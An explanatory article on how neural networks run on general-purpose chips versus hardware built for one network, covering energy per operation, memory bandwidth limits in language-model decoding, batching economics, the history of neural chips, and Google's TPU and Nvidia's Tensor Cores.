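# Neural networks on general-purpose and native hardware: efficiency, capability and the pace of AI progress

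## Running a neural network as software and building it as hardware

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many small, similar units called neurons. Almost every network in use today, including the large language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is stored as a file of numbers and a program, and runs on chips that could also run a different network or a weather forecast. Running a network this way is called emulation, which here does not mean copying a brain. The chip follows stored instructions and looks up stored numbers, and its wiring is not specific to that network. The alternative is native implementation, in which the hardware's own circuits or physical behaviour carry out the network's computation.

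### One neuron as a program and as a circuit

A neuron takes several numbers as inputs, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and passes the total through a simple nonlinear function. If the inputs are 1, 0.5 and 2, and the weights are 0.2, −0.4 and 0.3, the products are 0.2, −0.2 and 0.6, which sum to 0.6. A common nonlinearity leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so this neuron outputs 0.6. If the last weight were −0.3 instead, the total would be −0.6 and the output would be 0. Without the nonlinearity, any stack of neurons, however deep, would be equivalent to a single weighted sum.

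On an ordinary processor the neuron is a short loop:

```
sum = 0
for each input i:
    sum = sum + weight[i] × input[i]
output = f(sum)
```

On every pass through the loop, the processor fetches and decodes instructions, reads a weight and an input from memory, multiplies them, adds the product to the running sum, advances a counter and checks whether to repeat the loop. Only the multiplication and addition, together called a multiply-accumulate, are part of the neuron's computation. The other steps are needed because the processor is built to run any program, and fetching the numbers usually uses far more energy than multiplying them.

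The same neuron can also be built as an electronic circuit. *A Neural-Network Audio Synthesizer* (Thorson, Warthman and Holler, 1993) describes an Intel chip, the 80170, with 64 such neurons. Each had 128 inputs, and every input had its own multiplier and stored weight. The products were added on a shared summing line, and an amplifier with an S-shaped response supplied the nonlinearity. The circuit turned input voltages directly into an output, with no program loop and no fetching from memory. However, the amplifier magnified tiny disturbances on the summing line about a thousandfold, which caused audible noise in the instrument. The builders fixed this by feeding each signal into nine inputs at once. A digital circuit avoids this noise and can still take advantage of a fixed weight. For instance, multiplying a binary number by a fixed 4 only requires shifting the wires two places, so the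 circuit needs no multiplier.

### Layers, training and the two stages of a reply

Neurons come in layers, and all the neurons in a layer can read the same inputs. If each row of a table W holds one neuron's weights, and x is the list of inputs, the layer's output is f(Wx), a matrix multiplication followed by the nonlinearity f. A layer of 4,096 neurons with 4,096 inputs has about 16.8 million weights and needs the same number of multiply-accumulates, which are independent enough to run in parallel.

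Training sets the network's weights. A program repeatedly shows the network examples, measures its errors and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce them. Inference is the use of the trained network. The weights don't change during inference, so a manufacturer could conceivably build them into a chip.

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and nearly all current models use the Transformer architecture. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) contrasts the two stages of inference. In the first, prefill, the model reads the whole prompt at once. The chip uses each weight it fetches for many tokens, so arithmetic tends to limit the speed. In the second, decoding, the model produces its answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the one before. In an ordinary dense model,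 the chip must fetch all the weights again for every token, so memory limits the speed.

Decoding also relies on the KV cache. A Transformer's attention mechanism compares each new token with all the earlier ones. To avoid repeated computation, the model stores two lists of numbers (a "key" and a "value") for each earlier token at every layer, so the cache grows with the length of the text. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, calculate that the cache for Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion weights, takes about 0.54 GB at 4,000 tokens and 17.2 GB at 128,000. The weights take 16 GB at 16 bits each. The older Llama 2 7B needs four times as much cache per token because its attention units don't share entries. Model designers introduced sharing to suit the memory system, and they are still changing their networks, which creates a difficulty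 for anyone who wants to build a fixed network into a chip.

Batching is the usual remedy for slow memory. The chip serves many users together, fetching each weight once and applying it to each user's current token. Batching helps much less with the KV cache, because each user has a separate one.

### Four measures that can move apart

Claims about faster or more efficient hardware can refer to at least four quantities: energy per token, cost per token, speed for one user, and total throughput across all users. A simple model from Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, shows how they separate. For short texts on a single chip, the time for one decoding step is the larger of two terms:

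time per step = max( pN / B , 2Nb / C )

N is the number of weights and p is the number of bytes per weight, so pN / B is the time to read all the weights at memory bandwidth B. The other term is the time to do the arithmetic, which takes two operations per weight for each of b users, at C operations per second.

The H100, a data-centre chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022, reads 3.35 terabytes a second from memory and performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second. When it runs Llama 3 8B, reading the weights takes 4.8 milliseconds and the arithmetic for one user takes 0.016 milliseconds, so with one user the chip's arithmetic units are idle nearly all the time. The table assumes Erdil's rental price of $2 an hour and a constant draw of 700 watts, the chip's rated maximum.

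| Users in the batch | Speed for one user | Total throughput | Cost per million tokens | Energy per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 209 tokens/s | 209 tokens/s | $2.65 | 3.3 J |
| 100 | 209 tokens/s | 20,900 tokens/s | $0.027 | 0.033 J |
| 600 | 103 tokens/s | 61,900 tokens/s | $0.009 | 0.011 J |

Serving a hundred users at once instead of one improves three of the measures a hundredfold without changing the speed for each user. Serving 600 makes tokens cheaper still, but users wait twice as long for each one. These are ideal figures. With 4,000 tokens of context per user, the caches of about 120 users would fill the H100's 80 GB of memory, and rereading the caches at every step would slow everyone down well before that.

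Generating output faster for one user can also raise the cost. An operator can split a neural network across many chips so that each reads only a share of the weights, but then the chips must exchange results at every layer. In Erdil's model, the fastest arrangement on a large group of chips uses about three times as much chip time per token as the arithmetic alone requires.

Electricity is a small part of the cost of producing tokens. At an assumed price of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, 700 watts costs 7 cents an hour, compared with the $2 hourly rental. A chip that used a tenth of the energy but was otherwise identical would make tokens only about 3 percent cheaper. Energy use can matter more than this saving implies because power often limits how much computing a data centre can hold, as Ma and Patterson point out.

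A claim that a chip is "ten times more efficient" therefore means very little on its own. Xu, Banerjee and Gupta (2025), in *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks*, ask that energy figures be reported with the batch size, text length and number format, and that they cover the whole machine, including memory and network.

### From emulation to native implementation

Between the loop and the circuit lies a range of machines, and each step along it trades some flexibility for efficiency.

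The central processing unit (CPU) of an ordinary computer is at the emulation end. It can run any program, but with lower performance. *Pipeline-Native Transformers* (2026) lists typical CPU speeds of one trillion operations a second and 50 gigabytes a second from memory. At that bandwidth, Llama 3 8B could produce about three tokens a second for one user. The H100 could produce 209, which is higher by exactly the ratio of the two memory bandwidths, so its much faster arithmetic doesn't increase the speed for a single user.

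A graphics processing unit (GPU), such as the H100, runs thousands of similar operations in parallel. It is programmable, but it performs poorly on work that branches unpredictably or accesses memory irregularly. As Patel and Singh describe, Nvidia's recent GPUs also contain Tensor Cores, circuits built specifically to multiply matrices, which account for the chip's advertised speed. A network on a GPU is therefore already partly native. The pattern of multiply-accumulates is built into the silicon, while the weights, the order of the layers and most of the rest are in software. "Emulated" and "native" are two ends of a scale, and a GPU falls between them, even though most people would call it general-purpose.

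Matrix accelerators are more specialised. Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) is built around a grid of multipliers through which data flows from one operation to the next without returning to memory. This specialisation makes them less flexible. Xu and colleagues describe some accelerators that must pad inputs of varying length or recompile their programs, and others that hand unsupported operations back to a CPU or GPU, which can sharply increase the delay. Even so, these chips train models as well as run them, and Ma and Patterson wrote in January 2026 that nobody had yet designed a GPU or TPU solely for language-model inference.

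Some start-ups design chips for a single architecture, as Etched does for Transformers. Such a chip can be loaded with new weights, so it can run later models if they are Transformers of a kind its designers anticipated. If another architecture largely displaced Transformers, the chip would have little use.

A chip for one model fixes the weights as well. The start-up Taalas has built one, the HC1, around a Llama model with 8 billion weights. Buyers can't replace the model, but the weights take up less space and the chip is simpler, because writable memory needs extra wiring and control circuits. *Physical Foundation Models* (Wright, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an example in which a programmable memory cell is more than ten times larger than a read-only one. The KV cache still has to be writable because it changes with every token.

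Physical neural networks are the furthest from software. In them, the natural dynamics of a device, such as light passing through patterned glass, perform the computation. Wright and colleagues propose building entire models at the scale of language models this way, with both architecture and weights set at manufacture. These devices could not be reprogrammed, their arithmetic would be inexact, and each copy would differ slightly from the others and drift as it aged. No such device exists at that scale, and the proposed design would still need programmable electronics around it to adapt the model to particular tasks.

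### An old idea with a poor record

Neural hardware is much older than modern deep learning. Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, first ran his Perceptron in 1957 as a program on an IBM 704. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Learning in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) puts that computer's speed at 12,000 multiplications a second. He then built the Perceptron as a machine, with 400 photocells as its input and electric motors that turned potentiometers (adjustable resistors) to set the weights. His group did not finish a larger successor, which stored 12,000 weights in magnetic cores, until 1967. By then ordinary computers could simulate such networks faster than the purpose-built machines could run them.

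Much the same thing happened in the next wave. In *Deep Learning Hardware*, LeCun (2019) describes the chips his group made at Bell Laboratories from 1986 on. The first was an array of 144 tiny resistors with fixed weights. The group soon found that fixing the weights was a serious limitation, and that the amplifiers and signal converters around the array cancelled the benefit of making the resistors so small. A later analog chip, ANNA, had changeable weights and read handwritten digits about 500 times faster than the best workstations, with comparable accuracy. It came close to commercial use before software on standard signal processors replaced it, and within two years reconfigurable off-the-shelf chips had matched its speed.

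Intel announced the 80170 in 1989. According to the Computer History Museum, there was at least one attempt to build a missile seeker around it, but the columnist John Dvorak wrote that "Nobody at Intel knows what to make of this thing." Thorson and colleagues, one of whom managed Intel's neural-network products, expected neural networks in hardware to outnumber those in software within a decade, but they were badly wrong.

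LeCun attributes the later success of GPUs to wide availability, programmability and good software, all of which the special chips lacked. Wright and colleagues accept that fixing weights in hardware used to be close to nonsensical, because in the 1980s each task needed its own network. They argue that one large model now serves a great many tasks, so a chip that can run only that model might still get enough use. This seems right, but developers replace these models roughly every year, and a fixed chip would have to earn back its cost in about that time.

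### The forecasting question

Estimates of the gain from redesigning hardware vary enormously, and so does the evidence behind them. Wright and colleagues relay reports that the HC1 has roughly ten times the speed for one user and a tenth of the power consumption of GPUs running the same model. They also cite a predicted thousandfold gain in energy efficiency for the design of a different hardwired chip. Their own rough calculations suggest that optical devices could use 10,000 to 100 million times less energy per inference than digital hardware, depending on the size of the model.

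Any such gain must be measured against chips that keep improving. If GPUs got better by 1.5 times a year, a rate Wright and colleagues use as an upper bound, they would close a tenfold lead in under six years and a thousandfold lead in about seventeen. A new design that takes several years to reach the market loses part of its advantage before it is released.

The effect on AI progress depends on which of the four measures improves and on what is scarce. In the example above, a tenfold cut in energy made tokens 3 percent cheaper, but in a data centre that had run out of power and could still buy more chips, the same cut could allow up to ten times as many tokens. A chip with fixed weights cannot train the model it holds, so it can contribute to AI progress only by running already trained models faster or at lower cost.

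## Where general-purpose chips spend time and energy

A programmable chip spends energy in at least four ways that a circuit built for one network could partly avoid. It fetches and schedules instructions, moves numbers between memory and its arithmetic units, calculates with more digits than the network needs, and supplies power to circuits that the network doesn't use. When the chip is producing text, moving numbers usually uses more energy than the rest.

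Energy and time add up differently. Karfakis, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TokenJoule*, model the energy of one step of computation as

E = Σ Nᵢeᵢ + P × T

Nᵢ is how many times the chip performs an action, such as a multiplication or the reading of a byte from memory, and eᵢ is the energy of doing it once. P is the static power, which the chip draws even when its circuits aren't switching, and T is how long the step takes. Every action adds to the energy, but the parts of a chip work in parallel, so the slowest part largely determines the time. Work that finishes sooner elsewhere uses energy without adding delay. On Nvidia's A100, the predecessor of the H100, runs that took the same time to within 10 percent differed in energy use by a factor of up to 6.6.

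### Energy per operation and per memory access

The best-known energy figures come from a 2014 keynote by Mark Horowitz, an electrical engineer at Stanford University. They describe chips with 45-nanometre features, which were already a few years old by then. *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* (2026) lists his numbers beside those for a 7-nanometre Google chip, the TPUv4i. Karfakis and colleagues list measurements for the A100, and *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026) gives two coefficients for the H100. The table uses picojoules (pJ), or trillionths of a joule.

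| Action | Horowitz, 45 nm | TPUv4i, 7 nm | A100 | H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add two 8-bit integers | 0.03 | | | |
| Add two 32-bit integers | 0.1 | 0.03 | | |
| Multiply two 32-bit floating-point numbers | 3.7 | 1.31 | | |
| One 16-bit floating-point operation in a matrix unit | | | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| The same operation in a general vector unit | | | 13.0 | |
| Read 64 bits from on-chip memory | 10–100 | | 102–301 | |
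| Read 64 bits from off-chip memory | 1,300–2,600 | 250–450 | 839 | 748 |

Between 45 and 7 nanometres, the energy needed for arithmetic fell to about a third, while a read from ordinary off-chip memory (DRAM) still took about 1,300 pJ. The figure for the TPUv4i is lower because it uses high-bandwidth memory (HBM), in which stacked DRAM chips sit beside the processor in the same package, so the wires are short and numerous.

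The A100 also uses HBM, and its figure is higher mainly because it covers more of the data's path. Of the 13.1 pJ that the A100 uses to fetch one bit, Karfakis and colleagues assign 4.6 pJ to the memory and 8.5 pJ to overhead inside the GPU. Comparing two chips by energy per bit therefore requires checking how much of the path each figure covers.

For a neural network, the most important ratio is between the energy used to fetch a weight and the energy used to compute with it. By the H100 coefficients, reading a 16-bit weight takes 187 pJ, while the multiplication and addition that use it take about 1 pJ together. A chip that uses each weight only once per fetch therefore spends about 180 times as much energy on fetching as on arithmetic.

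### A video encoder, customised step by step

*Understanding Sources of Inefficiency in General-Purpose Chips* (Hameed, Qadeer and colleagues, 2011) examines the overhead of general-purpose processors in detail, using video compression as its example. It compares a standard high-definition encoder (H.264) running on a design with four simple processors to a dedicated circuit for the same job. The processors used 500 times as much energy per frame.

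Each frame needed about 8.6 billion instructions at roughly 140 pJ each. The useful operations were mostly additions and subtractions on 8- to 16-bit integers, which needed only a few tenths of a picojoule. Eliminating the energy used to fetch instructions would have raised efficiency by less than a third. Even if everything except the arithmetic units had used no energy, the gain would have been only 20-fold. The remaining factor of 25 must therefore come from the arithmetic units themselves. Presumably they spent much of their energy calculating memory addresses and handling small numbers in circuits made for larger ones.

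The group then customised the processors in stages.

| Design | Energy per frame, relative to the dedicated circuit | Gain over the starting design |
|---|---|---|
| Four general processors | 500× | |
| Added parallel units and combined instructions | 50× | 10× |
| Added custom storage and arithmetic for each part of the encoder | 3× | about 160× |
| Dedicated circuit | 1× | 500× |

In the first stage, one instruction operated on 8 to 18 numbers at once, and the processor issued two or three instructions together. Ordinary processors and GPUs use these methods. They helped, but about 90 percent of the energy still went to overhead, because the operations themselves used so little.

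In the second, more drastic stage, the group built a grid that compared 256 pairs of pixels in one clock cycle. It was designed for a task that takes up much of the encoder's time, searching the previous frame for a block of pixels that resembles the current one. Registers around the grid could shift the whole image sideways or up and down. Pixels stayed next to the circuits that needed them, and one instruction started hundreds of operations. Arithmetic now accounted for about 40 percent of the energy used in this unit. A part of the encoder that processes its data serially gained much less, about eightfold, because little of its work could be done in parallel.

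The final design was still a processor that ran instructions, yet it came within a factor of three of the dedicated circuit. This suggests that programmability itself was not the main source of inefficiency. Most of the loss came from doing too little work per instruction and from sending data through general-purpose storage. But the processor was heavily customised, with two or three special units for each part of the algorithm, and a different application could not have used most of them.

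The 500-fold gap does not apply to AI chips. Hameed and colleagues note that floating-point operations use about ten times as much energy as the small integer operations in their encoder, so the same overhead matters less. They also warn that a dedicated circuit and a processor will use similar amounts of energy when most of it goes to memory accesses. This is true of language-model decoding unless the dedicated circuit also changes where the weights are stored.

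### What remains of the overhead on an AI chip

When a CPU multiplies matrices, it uses most of the energy on control logic and on accessing registers and on-chip memory (Jouppi, 2025, *Architectures for the AI Era*). AI chips have removed much of this overhead. On Nvidia's A100, a 16-bit operation uses 18 times as much energy in the general vector units as in the matrix units (Tensor Cores), which do nearly all of a language model's arithmetic.

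Scheduling still takes time, because a GPU runs a network as a sequence of small programs called kernels. Karfakis and colleagues assume that each kernel takes at least 5 microseconds, however little it does. That minimum is negligible in training, where each kernel does a lot of work. But when decoding for one user, a fast GPU can read a layer of an 8-billion-weight model in about 100 microseconds, so four tiny kernels per layer would add about a fifth to the time.

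Matrix units also have a fixed shape, which a task may not fill. When the A100 decodes Llama 3.1 8B for a few users, it has only a few rows of numbers to multiply, so it pads the rest of each block with zeros. Karfakis and colleagues found that the chip then performs up to 64 times as many matrix operations as the model needs. Operations on zeros use about half the energy of real ones, so at that maximum the padding uses about 33 times as much energy as the useful arithmetic. The padding doesn't slow the output, because the chip is waiting for memory anyway. But the padding and the on-chip traffic it causes account for up to 20.5 percent of the energy the chip uses to switch its circuits.

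Idle circuits leak current as well. Xue and Huang (2025), in *ReGate*, simulated chips modelled on four generations of Google's TPU and found that static power made up 30 to 72 percent of the energy the chips used while busy. In decoding, the large matrix arrays sit idle most of the time, but they contribute only 8 to 14 percent of the static energy. Xue and Huang's design switches off unused parts of the chip when this will save more energy than the switching uses. It saved 15.5 percent of the energy on average and slowed the chip by less than half a percent. Eliminating static power altogether would improve efficiency by at most 3.6 times in their worst case, and no real chip could do that, since the circuits in use leak too. Unused circuits therefore waste energy, but not enough to explain a hundredfold gap.

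### One token on an H200

Nvidia's H200 is an H100 with larger and faster memory. Nvidia lists 141 GB of memory, a bandwidth of 4.8 terabytes a second and a maximum power of 700 watts. Like Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B has 16 GB of weights at 16 bits each.

Suppose one user is waiting for the next token. The chip represents the latest token as a list of 4,096 numbers and takes it through the model's 32 layers in order. At each layer it reads about half a gigabyte of weights from HBM, multiplies the list by them, compares the result with the stored keys and values of earlier tokens, and passes a new list to the next layer. The last layer's output determines the next token. To produce another, the chip must read the weights from HBM again, starting with the first layer's, because its caches hold only tens of megabytes.

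Reading all the weights takes

16 GB ÷ 4.8 TB/s = 3.3 milliseconds

so the speed for one user cannot exceed about 300 tokens a second, however fast the arithmetic is. Lenovo Press gives the H200's 16-bit rate as 990 trillion operations a second, the same as the H100's, so the arithmetic again takes 0.016 milliseconds, half a percent of the time needed to read the weights. (Nvidia advertises 1,979 trillion, which applies only when half the weights in a particular pattern are zero.)

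Energy use is just as uneven. If the H100 coefficients also hold for the H200, which has the same processor design, reading the weights takes about 1.5 joules per token and the arithmetic takes 0.008 joules. At 300 tokens a second, reading the weights alone would draw about 450 watts.

Excess precision matters here mainly because it adds to this traffic. Storing the weights at 8 bits would shrink the same model to 8 GB, raise the maximum speed to 600 tokens a second and halve the energy needed to read the weights. Reducing the energy used for multiplication would save at most a few thousandths of a joule.

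*Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) lists the H200 NVL, an air-cooled version of the H200. It has 16 percent less peak arithmetic throughput than the H100 but 43 percent more memory bandwidth, so it should decode about 1.4 times as fast as the H100 for one user.

### What batching shares

Users in a batch share the weights, but each has a separate KV cache, which takes up 0.54 GB at 4,000 tokens. For b users with texts of that length, each step moves 16 + 0.54b GB. The table gives ideal figures for the H200, with energy in millijoules per token. It leaves out static power, traffic within the chip and the small amount of arithmetic in attention.

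| Users | Speed for one user | Total throughput | Reading weights | Reading KV cache | Arithmetic | Total energy per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 290 tokens/s | 290 tokens/s | 1,495 mJ | 50.5 mJ | 8.3 mJ | 1,554 mJ |
| 16 | 195 tokens/s | 3,120 tokens/s | 93.4 mJ | 50.5 mJ | 8.3 mJ | 152 mJ |
| 200 | 39 tokens/s | 7,740 tokens/s | 7.5 mJ | 50.5 mJ | 8.3 mJ | 66 mJ |

When 200 users share each read of the weights, each user's share of the energy for that read falls 200-fold. The energy each user needs for reading the cache stays the same, so total energy per token drops only 23-fold, and the cache accounts for three-quarters of what remains. Beyond about 30 users, the chip moves more cache data than weight data.

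With 4,000 tokens per user, arithmetic never becomes the limit, because the memory is full at about 230 users and the arithmetic for 200 users takes only an eighth of the step. If the caches were negligible, arithmetic would become the limit at about 206 users.

The cache takes much more memory and energy with long texts. At 128,000 tokens, each user's cache takes up 17.2 GB, and only seven users fit on the chip. Serving seven users instead of one reduces the energy per token from 3.1 joules to 1.8, but the cache accounts for 1.6 of those 1.8 joules. This limits the savings from a chip with built-in weights, which would eliminate only the weight traffic. That traffic uses nearly all the energy for one user with a short text, but only a small share for a large batch with long texts.

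Memory capacity has a large effect on energy because it determines the batch size. Nvidia advertises the H200 as 1.9 times faster than the H100 at running Llama 2 70B, although its bandwidth is only 1.4 times higher. According to the comparison's notes, the H100 served a batch of 8 and the H200 a batch of 32. The 1.9 figure refers to total throughput, so each user doesn't necessarily get answers 1.9 times sooner.

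Karfakis and colleagues found the same effect in a simulation of Qwen3-235B, a much larger open model. They compared HBM with GDDR7, the memory used in ordinary graphics cards, giving GDDR7 the same bandwidth and about three times the capacity. Fetching a bit from GDDR7 takes 1.4 times as much energy as fetching it from HBM. When each user needed more than 20 tokens a second, batches had to be small, and HBM produced 12 to 15 percent more tokens per joule. At lower speeds, GDDR7's extra capacity allowed larger batches, and it produced up to 2.3 times as many tokens per joule as HBM.

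In their model, faster arithmetic can also make decoding more efficient, despite the common view that it is useless there. For DeepSeek-V3 on 144 GPUs, doubling the arithmetic rate saved 31 percent of the energy per token and doubling the memory bandwidth saved 26 percent, if the operator also readjusted the batch size and the division of work among chips. Faster arithmetic allowed larger batches within the same limit on waiting time. With the old settings, neither change saved more than 6 percent.

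### Memory and latency limits

Memory speed has long grown more slowly than arithmetic speed. Ma and Patterson calculate that the 64-bit arithmetic rate of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while memory bandwidth rose 17-fold. They expect the gap to keep widening.

The bandwidth of an HBM stack rose from 128 gigabytes a second in 2013 to about 2,000 in 2026, but HBM is becoming harder to make. Its price rose by 35 percent from 2023 to 2025, both per gigabyte and per unit of bandwidth. Over roughly the same period, the price of ordinary DDR4 memory fell by about half, before all memory prices surged in 2026. DRAM chips are also gaining capacity more slowly. A fourfold increase used to take three to six years, and the latest one will take more than ten.

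Meanwhile, the models need more memory. Reasoning models write long sequences of intermediate tokens before they answer, which lengthens the KV cache. Mixture-of-experts models contain many alternative blocks of weights and use only a few for each token. This keeps the arithmetic per token modest, but the system must still store all the blocks.

Latency, the delay before a result arrives, is a separate problem. When an operator divides a model among several chips to speed it up for one user, the common method requires two exchanges of results per layer. Eight H200s running Llama 3.1 8B could together read the weights in 0.42 milliseconds, enough for 2,400 tokens a second. But the model's 32 layers require 64 exchanges per token. If each takes 5 microseconds (an assumed figure), they add 0.32 milliseconds and reduce the speed to about 1,360 tokens a second. The messages are small, so a network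 with more bandwidth would hardly help. Ma and Patterson argue that designers have optimised these networks for bandwidth because training needs it, and that inference needs lower latency instead.

Several of the remedies that Ma and Patterson propose keep the chip programmable. Putting arithmetic circuits in the bottom layer of an HBM stack would reduce power by a factor of two to three at the same bandwidth, because the data would travel less far. Stacking memory directly on a processor could raise the bandwidth, though such a stack is hard to cool. In simulations by Karfakis and colleagues, a chip with the A100's arithmetic technology and memory stacked on top had 1.85 times the A100's total throughput when decoding with a small DeepSeek model, under a power limit of 250 watts instead of 400. Forecasts for native hardware should allow for similar gains in programmable chips.

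### Mead's factor of a thousand

Carver Mead, an engineer at the California Institute of Technology, is a founder of neuromorphic engineering, which builds electronics on principles borrowed from nervous systems. In *Neuromorphic Engineering* (2022), Mead compares the energy a server used for one operation in 2010 with the energy needed to switch a single transistor. The server used vastly more, which he attributes to two causes.

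One cause is the distance signals travel. To send a signal, a circuit must charge the wire that carries it, which takes energy proportional to CV², where C is the capacitance (how much charge the wire holds per volt) and V is the voltage. A long wire has far more capacitance than the transistor at its end, so most of the energy goes into charging wires. Mead estimates that digital designers lose a factor of more than 1,000 this way, and that sending a signal off the chip onto a circuit board loses at least another factor of 1,000. The other cause is the number of transistors involved. He cites a figure of about a million per processor core for floating-point arithmetic alone.

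Using data where they originate addresses the first cause. Mead writes that special-purpose digital chips designed this way have cut the power needed for the same operation by factors of 10 to 1,000, which is consistent with the video encoder's results.

More recent figures support his point about wires. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) gives the energy for switching a logic gate as 0.0001 to 0.1 pJ, for a 16-bit floating-point operation as about 0.15 pJ, and for moving one bit across a chip as 0.6 pJ. Moving a 16-bit number across the chip therefore takes about 64 times as much energy as one floating-point operation on it.

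How much of this a modern accelerator loses depends on how often it reuses each number. Multiplying and adding for one weight takes a minimum of about 0.3 pJ. When an H100 multiplies large matrices, as in training or in reading a prompt, its matrix units use about 1 pJ for this step, three to four times the minimum. In the H200 example with 200 users, the total is about 8 pJ per weight used, or 28 times the minimum. For a single user it is about 194 pJ, or about 650 times the minimum. These ratios are rough because they combine figures from different sources. Even so, Mead's factor has nearly disappeared from large matrix multiplications on GPUs, while most of it remains in decoding for one user.

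His estimate for signals that leave the chip is out of date for HBM. Because this memory sits in the same package as the processor, reading a bit from DRAM now takes about 5 pJ, eight times as much as moving it across the processor. On the A100, most of the energy needed to fetch a bit is used inside the GPU. Moving the memory closer therefore saves only part of the energy, and a designer who wants to save the rest has to store each weight beside the circuit that multiplies by it.

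Every digital accelerator still needs many transistors for each operation. One 16-bit operation uses as much energy as switching 1,500 gates, based on the lowest figure for the energy per gate. Shorter number formats reduce the number of gates needed. Fixing a weight permanently also reduces it, because multiplying by one known number takes fewer gates than multiplying by any number. Analog circuits reduce it further by multiplying in a single device, but the results are not exact.

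## Gains already made by GPUs, TPUs and chips with large on-chip memory

Chip designers have already removed most of the overhead of programmable arithmetic, without giving up programmability, by building chips in which one instruction starts many multiplications and each number read from memory is used in many of them. Decoding gained much less, because its speed depends on how fast the weights can be read from memory. The companies Groq and Cerebras addressed this by keeping the weights in on-chip memory.

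### How a systolic array reuses data

A systolic array is a grid of simple multipliers that pass numbers directly to their neighbours. In Google's version, every cell holds one weight. Inputs travel from left to right along the rows, and running totals travel down the columns.

In one example, a layer has two neurons, A and B, and receives the inputs 5 and 6. A's weights, 2 and 3, are in the left column, and B's weights, 4 and 1, are in the right column.

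1. The 5 enters the top-left cell, which multiplies it by 2 and passes 10 down.
2. The 5 moves right, where the next cell multiplies it by 4 and passes 20 down. At the same time the 6 enters the bottom-left cell, which multiplies it by 3 and adds the 10 from above. A's total is 28.
3. The 6 moves right. The last cell multiplies it by 1 and adds the 20 from above, so B's total is 26.

The next pair of inputs can start entering at step 2, so the cells stay busy. The chip reads each input once and uses it twice, and the partial sums never go back to memory.

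*In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) describes Google's first TPU, which has a grid of multiply-accumulate units with 256 rows and 256 columns. In each clock cycle, the chip reads 256 inputs from an on-chip buffer and performs 65,536 multiply-accumulates. One 12-byte instruction can send a batch of 200 input lists through the grid, requiring about 13 million multiply-accumulates. The control circuits take up 2 percent of the chip.

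The array reduces weight fetching only when the batch is large. At the TPU's memory bandwidth of 34 gigabytes a second, loading a new block of 65,536 one-byte weights takes about 1,350 clock cycles. A batch of 200 inputs then keeps the array busy for 200 cycles, or 15 percent of the time, while a single input keeps it busy for one cycle.

A larger grid does not always help either. One of Google's networks used a matrix of 600 by 600 weights, which the 256-wide grid covers in nine steps, taking 18 microseconds in total. A 512-wide grid would need only four steps, but each would take four times as long, bringing the total to 32 microseconds. Much of the larger grid would also be empty.

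### The first TPU and its baselines

Google began its TPU project in 2013, when it projected that three minutes of voice search a day per user would force it to double its data centres. The first TPU went into service in 2015. It handled only inference, but it could run several kinds of network, including one from AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a champion at Go.

Jouppi and colleagues compared Google's first TPU with two chips that Google was using at the time, an 18-core Intel Haswell CPU and an Nvidia K80 GPU, on six of Google's own applications. They measured speed as total throughput per chip, within the response times that the applications required.

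| Measure | TPU against Haswell CPU | TPU against K80 GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Speed, plain average (geometric mean) | 14.5× | 13.2× |
| Speed, weighted by how much Google used each application | 29.2× | 15.3× |
| Speed per watt, whole server | 17–34× | 14–16× |
| Speed per watt, leaving out the host CPU | 41–83× | 25–29× |

Several features of the comparison favoured the TPU. The TPU used 8-bit integers, while the K80 had no 8-bit mode and used floating-point numbers. Google had also switched off the K80's faster "boost" setting because its servers lacked the power and cooling to run it continuously. One application had to respond within 7 milliseconds, so the K80 could process only 16 requests at a time, compared with 200 for the TPU. This held the K80 to 37 percent of its maximum throughput.

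These are reasonable conditions for Google's purposes, but they make the result a comparison of products rather than architectures. The gain also varied greatly between networks, and one that spent most of its time waiting for weights ran no faster on the TPU than on the K80. Memory was already the main limit in 2015. In a model of the chip, giving the TPU the K80's faster type of memory raised its advantage per watt over the GPU from 25–29 times to 42–68 times.

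### One instruction, many operations

Nvidia introduced the Tensor Core in 2017. It multiplies small matrices, 4 by 4 in the first version. Each of the 16 results takes four multiply-accumulates, so multiplying two matrices takes 64. The two matrices contain only 32 input numbers, because each number is used four times. Performing the 64 operations separately would require fetching 128 inputs.

Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, quantifies the saving in *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023). He estimates that fetching and decoding an instruction and fetching its inputs takes 30 pJ, whatever the instruction does. The figures are for 45-nanometre circuits and exclude main memory. The last column is calculated from his energy figures.

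| Instruction | Energy of the arithmetic | Overhead as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| One 16-bit multiply-add | 1.5 pJ | 95% |
| Four 16-bit multiply-adds, summed | 6 pJ | 83% |
| 16-bit matrix multiplication (Tensor Core) | 110 pJ | 21% |
| 8-bit integer matrix multiplication (Tensor Core) | 160 pJ | 16% |

Dally gives 250 pJ for one instruction on an ARM processor core, in which a 16-bit addition needs only 0.032 pJ, so overhead takes 99.99 percent of the energy. On a Tensor Core, by contrast, eliminating instructions entirely would make 8-bit matrix arithmetic only 1.2 times as efficient.

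### Where Nvidia's factor of a thousand came from

The K20X, a GPU from 2012, could perform 3.94 trillion operations a second. The H100's advertised peak is about 4,000 trillion. Dally divides the increase into four factors, which multiply to 1,000.

| Source of the gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| Number formats, from 32-bit floating point to 8 bits | 16× |
| Complex instructions | 12.5× |
| Manufacturing process, from 28 to 5 nanometres | 2.5× |
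| Sparsity (skipping zeros) | 2× |

The thousandfold gain is in peak arithmetic per chip, so it overstates the improvement in efficiency. The H100 draws up to 700 watts, compared with up to 235 for the K20X, so the gain per joule is about 340-fold. Memory bandwidth, which is more relevant for decoding with one user, rose only 13-fold, from 250 to 3,350 gigabytes a second.

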